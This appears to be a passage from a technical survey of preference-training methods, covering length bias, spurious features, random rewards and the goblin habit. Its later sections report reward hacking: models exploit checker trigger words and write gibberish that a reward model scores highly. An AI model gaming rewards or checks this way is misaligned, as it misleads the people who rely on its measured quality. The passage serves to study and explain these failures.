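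On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training. With the length term, the win rate kept rising over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor long answers, so its bias can't explain the improvement. In other runs, models trained with the length term and a small $\beta$ gave answers of the same average length as models trained at $\beta = 0.5$. Their win rates were close to 20 percent better on dialogue and 15 percent better on summaries, so a small $\beta$ taught the policy something useful as well as verbosity.

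SimPO drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over tokens:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{T(y_c)}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T(y_r)}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

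| Training | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 17.4 | 27.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with a sum instead of the average | 11.9 | 19.1 |

When SimPO summed token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, it produced long, repetitive text. The pair above shows how this can happen. The chosen response starts 40 points behind because it is longer, so training has to inflate the probability of long text to put it ahead. The experiment shows that SimPO needs the average. It doesn't show that DPO does, because DPO's reference model removes the initial gap.

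Meng and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO with a summed reward, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. They caution that this correlation doesn't predict how much a model writes, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

Developers disagree about whether to average DPO's log-ratio over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses the average because a summed margin partly reflects response length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested averaging on a DPO variant that weights tokens by attention, and scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. The paper explains that averaging makes the policy maximize reward per token instead of total reward, and that it weakens the KL penalty.

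Averaging also introduces a length effect. If training fits the preferences exactly, two equally good responses to a prompt have the same average log-ratio, so one that is twice as long has twice the total log-ratio. For example, if the shorter response becomes twice as likely as before, the longer one becomes four times as likely.

### What the lengths on Anthropic's dialogues show

Ahmadian and colleagues report large differences in length between methods. These are the averages for their Llama-7B models on Anthropic's dialogue data:

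| Method | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| DPO | 104.4 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 60.6 |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 |
| REINFORCE with a token-level critic | 39.1 |
| PPO | 16.5 |

The methods differed in more than how they assign credit, so their answer lengths don't establish that response-level credit produces long answers and token-level credit short ones. DPO learned from a fixed set of labeled pairs, while the other methods trained on fresh responses scored by a reward model. Tuning differed too, and Ahmadian and colleagues list no search over learning rates for DPO.

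The two versions of REINFORCE are a closer comparison, because both used fresh responses and the same reward model. Adding a token-level critic shortened responses by only 8 tokens. PPO also has a critic, but its responses were less than half as long as those from REINFORCE with a critic, so most of PPO's brevity must come from something else, such as clipping, λ or tuning. PPO can also lengthen responses, as it did on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets.

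### Searching a DPO policy

In the beam search experiment described earlier, keeping more than five partial summaries at each step made the DPO model's summaries much longer and worse, even though the judge was again GPT-4. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization of the implicit reward, in which a wider search finds text that scores well but reads badly.

The growth in length is surprising because searching by total log-probability should, if anything, favor short text. However, many beam search programs remove this advantage by dividing the total by the length. The result therefore shows that long, poor summaries can score highly under a DPO policy, but not that DPO's sum is the cause.

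### Reward or method?

The strongest evidence that the reward causes verbosity comes from changing the preference data. On the Stack dataset, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. The correlation between the reward model's scores and response length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. After PPO, responses averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and AI judges preferred them to responses from ordinary PPO in 57 percent of comparisons. Balancing the data worked less well on RLCD, where the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty, often limited the growth in length, but responses always remained longer than before training.

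Rewards can favor length without any preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which the reward for GRPO came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, which carried 90.2 percent of the weight, but not more of those that required something to be absent. Responses grew longer during training, as they do with reward models.

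The preferences mostly explain why responses get longer, but the training method and its settings also affect how much longer they get. A small $\beta$ amplifies a slight preference for length, and because DPO trains on fixed pairs, it can't correct a policy whose responses have become much longer than those in the pairs. The threefold difference between REINFORCE and PPO under the same reward model shows that the rest of the training setup matters too.

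These results don't measure how much each cause contributes. Separating them would require training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then using the reward model to train other policies on fresh responses with REINFORCE, PPO and DPO, all tuned equally. Comparing the two DPO policies would show the effect of fresh responses scored by the reward model, and comparing REINFORCE with and without a critic would show the effect of token-level credit. Judging quality only between responses of similar length would keep the judge's length bias out of the result.

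## Which spurious features each method learns

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with high scores in training, although the score was meant to measure something else. Examples include length, particular words, formatting habits and stock openings. There is a strong argument that the way a method divides credit shouldn't determine which of these a model learns.

### Why the method should not matter

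The KL-penalized objective has a single best policy, given earlier, and REINFORCE and PPO both move toward it. DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for $r$ and the pairs cover the possible responses.

Suppose the word "notably" adds 0.2 to a response's score, appears in 10 percent of the reference model's responses, and is otherwise unrelated to quality. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of using the word by $e^{0.2/\beta} = e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so the word appears in 45 percent of responses. All three methods should reach this frequency, whether they treat the response or the token as the action.

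The argument assumes that the methods share a reward, that their updates are right on average, that they have enough fresh samples, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the best policy. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. REINFORCE and PPO can use the same scorer, but DPO fits its own log-ratio to the preferences, and that log-ratio can rate an unfamiliar response differently from a reward model trained on the same pairs. Clipping, division by response length, and an inaccurate critic with λ below 1 bias the updates. DPO draws no fresh samples, and the other methods draw a limited number. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, training can't adjust its behavior in each context separately.

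Without the KL penalty, which many developers of reasoning models leave out, all policies that always answer correctly tie for the highest score, including one that writes "notably" in every response. The starting model and the path of the updates then determine which of these policies training moves toward.

### Features that match the score by chance

Some spurious features correlate with high scores only by chance, in a particular batch or dataset. Others do so because the scorer gives them extra credit. More data removes the chance correlations but makes the model more reliably learn the features that get extra credit.

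Suppose a preference dataset contains 40 pairs in which exactly one response uses a rare word, and the word has no effect on the judges. The most likely split is 20 chosen and 20 rejected, but about one such word in 12 will split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14. A dataset contains thousands of rare words, so many of them will predict the label by chance. DPO trains on the same 40 pairs in every epoch, so an uneven split pushes the word's probability in the same direction each time. REINFORCE and PPO draw new responses for each batch, so the chance pushes cancel on average, although a habit can drift before they do.

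Accurate token-level credit would help with these features, because it gives no weight to a word that doesn't affect the expected score.

### Training on random rewards

If the scores are random, any feature correlates with them only by chance. The advantage is then independent of the response, so the expected update on fresh samples is zero, and the model should drift without improving.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with several others. They found a large improvement in accuracy on MATH-500. The table shows the change from the initial accuracy of 49.4 percent.

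| What earned a reward of 1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance, half of the time | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between these models and Qwen2.5-Math to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, before this training, to reason by writing Python code without running it. It did so in 65 percent of its answers, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. After training on spurious rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers contained code.

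The shift toward code accounts for at most about half of the gain. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9 percent, 11.5 points above its starting score.

Shao and colleagues first left open why training amplifies a model's existing habits, and later proposed clipping as the cause. The upper limit on the importance ratio stops probability increases sooner for rare tokens than for common ones. This could favor whatever the model already tends to write, even when the rewards carry no information. If this explanation is right, DPO wouldn't amplify habits in the same way, because it has no such clipping.

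Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this account. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that clipping gives no useful learning signal. It lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, but they find that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better performance. A policy that becomes more certain improves only if its most likely answers are good. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math.

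The loss of variety itself seems robust. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random rewards lowered entropy in base models from three families when the upper and lower clipping limits were equally far from 1. The lower limit raises entropy by keeping rare tokens from disappearing, while the upper limit reduces it. The upper limit may have the stronger effect partly because the two aren't equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. A token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2, but it has to fall by 0.22 to reach 0.8.

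Other critics question the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with simple prompting. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives a starting accuracy of 64.3 percent instead of 49.4. From there, random rewards would have added 6.5 points and correct ones 14.2. This correction is rough because a better prompt might also have helped the trained models.

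The test problems may also have leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, as Chen and colleagues discuss. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards for anything other than a correct answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random rewards therefore seem to make a model rely more on what it already does, and most of the reported gain may come from the benchmark and the prompt. The experiments don't show how much of the rest comes from clipping.

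### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feature that did raise the score. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI later found that the mentions were mainly in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

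The Nerdy personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains some of the model's use of "goblin" and "gremlin". To find the other causes, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited.

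OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Later training probably reinforced this habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. Many of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin," and a search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

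Token-level credit would not have prevented this. Suppose a scorer adds 0.2 for "goblin," and the policy uses the word in 10 percent of the places where it would fit. A perfect critic would give the word an advantage of +0.18 and the alternatives −0.02, because the word does raise the score. One score per response produces the same average update with more noise, so token-level credit would have reinforced the habit more efficiently.

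The credit assignment method might have affected how goblin mentions spread to other conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used or compare it with another. The original method also matters less because model outputs were reused as fine-tuning examples, and a model can learn to mention goblins just by imitating those examples.

### Trigger words planted in a checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted spurious features on purpose, whereas the goblins were discovered only after they appeared. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and altered the checker so that it accepted any response containing a certain word as correct.

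Accuracy varied widely with which word earned the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, reports accuracy of 85.6 percent with an accurate checker, 64.3 percent when "Certainly" earned the reward, and 0.6 percent when "python" did.

When the rewarded word was "Certainly," the model put it at the start and mostly solved the problem as before. But once nearly every response earns the reward, the advantages are zero and the model stops learning arithmetic. When the rewarded word was "python," the model also began to write code, followed by an invented output with the wrong number. The checker rewarded these answers too, so training replaced a method that worked with one that gave wrong answers.

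The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much the word raised a response's score relative to other responses. A word that brought an undeserved reward only half the time did not cause this damage. Checkers that rejected correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format.

The main experiments used GRPO with the loss averaged over all tokens. Dr. GRPO and SAPO, which also assign one advantage to a whole response, gave similar results. This fits the view that the checker determines which feature a model learns, but the experiments did not include PPO or DPO.

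Accurate token-level credit would probably have sped up the failure with "Certainly". Once that word appears, the reward is guaranteed, so the word gets all the credit and every later token has an advantage of zero.

### Exploiting a reward model

A reward model has many such triggers, and nobody knows in advance what they are. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) read responses from ordinary PPO training and found three recurring patterns. Some responses were nearly meaningless strings of words that the reward model scored highly. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model wrote of "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens." Other responses were far too long, and some stayed on topic but ignored the request. A user who asked for a price comparison between trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas got a long description of Caribbean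 beaches and resorts instead.

Fu and colleagues catalogued these patterns only under PPO, so their results can't show that PPO learns different features from other methods. They also compared how often training went wrong under four algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) resembles PPO but has no clipping. In the table, exploitation means the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate assigned by an AI judge fell, and collapse means both fell. Win rates compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

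| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Gradual exploitation | Exploitation, then collapse to 0.40 | Mostly stable | Slightly below GRPO |
| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation, then collapse to 0 | Collapse from about 0.5 to 0 | Mild exploitation late in training | Highest final win rate |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exploitation, then collapse | Stable, below DPO | Exploitation, from 0.68 to 0.52 | About 0.74 |
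| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Stable, little improvement | Improvement to 0.84 | About 0.77 |

Only the methods with a critic collapsed. Fu and colleagues suspect that very large rewards destabilize the critic's predictions, which leads to overly large policy updates. The collapse is a training failure rather than a spurious feature, because the reward model's score also falls.

Exploitation also occurred without a critic, most clearly in Llama trained with GRPO. The base model seems to matter as much as the algorithm, since no method exploited the reward for long on Qwen3-4B-Base. Differences in learning rate and training time also complicate the comparison. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's, which may explain some of its exploitation. The comparison is fairer on Gemma2-9B, where PPO, GRPO and DPO used the same policy learning rate and number of passes over the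 data. PPO collapsed there, GRPO showed mild exploitation and DPO did best.

DPO's good results also need careful interpretation. DPO never trained against the reward model whose score the researchers tracked, so its training didn't reward exploiting that model's weaknesses. Its own implicit reward could have different weaknesses, which this measurement would miss.

Changing only the reward, with the same algorithm, had a very large effect. Fu and colleagues replaced the raw score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference model. A response that scores 1 point above the reference then gets a reward of 0.73, and one that scores 3 points above gets 0.95, so raising the score further adds almost nothing. In a separate experiment with Gemma2-2B, the model trained with PPO on the raw score won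 0.1 percent of length-corrected comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, while the model trained with PPO on the sigmoid reward won 70.8 percent.

### Exact words or hidden representations

DPO differs from the other methods in the reward itself. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so the two types differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit model computes it from its hidden representation of the response (the internal state described earlier), and the implicit model uses DPO's log-ratio.

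To see how this affects generalization, they worked out how one training pair changes the score of a new response. For simplicity they held the hidden representations $h$ fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle,$$

where $\bar y$ is the new response to prompt $\bar x$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The new response gains if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The words themselves matter only through the representation, and representations of texts with similar meanings tend to be similar.

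For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the preceding texts, multiplied by a coefficient. For a new token $a$ after text $s_a$ and a chosen token $b$ after text $s_b$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - \pi(a \mid s_b) - \pi(b \mid s_a) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_a)\,\pi(v \mid s_b),$$

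where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the next word after either text is "agree" with probability 0.4, "concur" with probability 0.3 and one other word with probability 0.3. If the chosen response contains "agree," the coefficient for "agree" in a new response is +0.54 and the coefficient for "concur" is −0.36. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its synonyms, because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1. Lowering the probability of a word in the rejected response likewise tends to raise the probability of its synonyms. A paraphrase of the chosen response can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it.

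That happened in a controlled test by Razin and colleagues, who wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained four small language models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases.

| Responses | Explicit reward model, accuracy | Implicit reward model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, training prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 1 | 0.022 |
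| Paraphrased, new prompts | 1 | 0.019 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.02 means the implicit models almost always ranked the disagreeing paraphrase above the agreeing one. Training on eight fixed responses is an extreme case, because it does little to make the models learn anything beyond the wording.

More realistic tests gave a weaker form of the same result. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on these responses and on the original test set. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, however, implicit rewards did as well or better. DPO is therefore sensitive to wording, but it doesn't always generalize worse than explicit reward models.

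Razin and colleagues also show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, which rules out a common explanation for its disadvantage. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model judged new examples with an accuracy of 0.993, slightly better than the explicit model's 0.980, even though it couldn't write a single correct route.

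DPO is more likely than an explicit reward model to learn a spurious preference for particular words that happened to be common in chosen responses, and less likely to extend it to synonyms. An explicit reward model can apply a preference across different wordings, which helps if the preference is for correct answers and hurts if it is for flattery. Training against that model with PPO or REINFORCE would then reinforce new ways of expressing the preference as they appear in sampled responses. The effects on trained policies are inferred, because Razin and colleagues measured how reward models rank responses, not what policies write.

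### Cues from the models that wrote the data

Preference data can also contain a shortcut that no judge put there. Some developers make pairs cheaply by having two models answer each prompt and labeling the larger model's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this can go wrong. If the larger model shows a feature such as bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

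$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If 80 percent of one model's responses and 30 percent of the other's use bullet points, bullet points predict the label 75 percent of the time. Generating more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure, unlike with the accidental cues described above. The average can also hide stronger cues. If one model uses more headings in mathematics and the other uses more in code, the difference may vanish overall, but a model trained on the pairs can still use it if it distinguishes the subjects.

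The cues were strong in measured data. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82 percent of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. Two OLMo 2 models showed no such difference in length, but a simple classifier could still tell their grade-school math solutions apart using formatting such as bold type. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83 percent for this pair and 100 percent for another pair of models.

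DPO training on pairs from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 points, although models trained on such pairs learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more accurately during training. Curci and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned the cues instead of quality.

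Their test of that explanation is indirect. They drew responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, which should weaken any one model's cues. The average gain over the untrained model rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and by smaller amounts for two other models, but a fourth, Mistral-7B, didn't benefit. The new datasets also ranked the generating models by benchmark score instead of size, so diversity may not account for all the improvement.

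The problem comes from the preference pairs, and the formula doesn't depend on DPO, so an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same shortcut and pass it on to PPO. Curci and colleagues didn't test this. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that DPO would be more sensitive than an explicit reward model to cues in exact wording, but a reward model that scores hidden representations may detect formatting and tone just as easily.

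### Training on ties

If the data reward a spurious feature, one remedy is to add pairs in which only that feature differs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study this for DPO. In a tie, two responses are equally good but differ in a feature such as the number of emojis, and each wins half of the time. If the policy's implicit reward differs by $m$ between them, the average loss is

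$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Training on ties therefore teaches the policy to be indifferent to the feature.

Moya and colleagues state that without such a remedy, a model can keep relying on spurious features even with unlimited data. In their analysis, this happens when a spurious feature is more common in preferred responses or correlates with a feature that matters. Both conditions are properties of the data's source, so more data from that source won't change them.

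The same-optimum argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy can represent the true reward. If both assumptions hold, unlimited data with enough variety would lead DPO to ignore features that don't affect preferences. Lasting reliance on a spurious feature therefore requires some mismatch, for example when the model can't detect part of what makes a response good and the spurious feature correlates with that part. Real preference data very likely contain such mismatches, so this reliance is a practical failure of the assumption that the model is flexible enough.

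Ties with larger margins are more useful because a tie changes the policy in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 has about 7.6 times the effect of an otherwise identical one with a margin of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore train with DPO once, keep the ties with the largest margins, and train again from the start with those ties included.

The method was tested on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in two tasks with planted spurious features. In one, the model recommended hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality in the training data. In the other, the safer of two responses was always right and usually had more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations, so a model that relied on the spurious features would do badly.

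| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Selected ties considerably reduced reliance on spurious features, though the emoji model still made many mistakes. The method also requires knowing which features are spurious, because someone has to write a version of a response that changes only those features. For the Nerdy reward, nobody would have thought to write ties with and without goblins before the goblins appeared.

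### An experiment that would compare the methods

Egashira and colleagues planted spurious features in training with GRPO and its variants, and Moya and colleagues planted different ones in training with DPO. None of the studies above compares REINFORCE, PPO and DPO on the same planted feature, and such an experiment may not exist yet.

An experiment could use the earlier example, in which "notably" adds 0.2 to a response's score. A program would compute each score from the response's quality plus this bonus, then label pairs of the reference model's responses using Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the reference model uses the word 10 percent of the time, the best policy under the KL penalty uses it 45 percent of the time, so researchers could compare any method's result with a known target.

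| Training run | Compare with | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on the program's score | The 45 percent target | Limited samples and parameter sharing |
| PPO on the program's score | REINFORCE on the same score | Token-level advantages, if both use the same clipping |
| REINFORCE on a reward model trained on the pairs | REINFORCE on the program's score | Errors of the explicit reward model |
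| DPO on new pairs from the current policy, labeled by the program | REINFORCE on the program's score | The implicit reward |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | DPO on new pairs | Stale data |

Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds and with the bonus set to zero. Without the bonus, any change in the word's frequency would come from chance or a biased update, and accurate token-level credit should reduce the variation between seeds. With the bonus, token-level credit should help the policy reach 45 percent sooner but shouldn't change the word's final frequency.

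The researchers would also count synonyms such as "remarkably," which should become more frequent under the explicit reward model than under DPO if Razin and colleagues' results also hold for generated text. A second set of prompts, for which the word is not rewarded, would show how far the habit spreads under each method.
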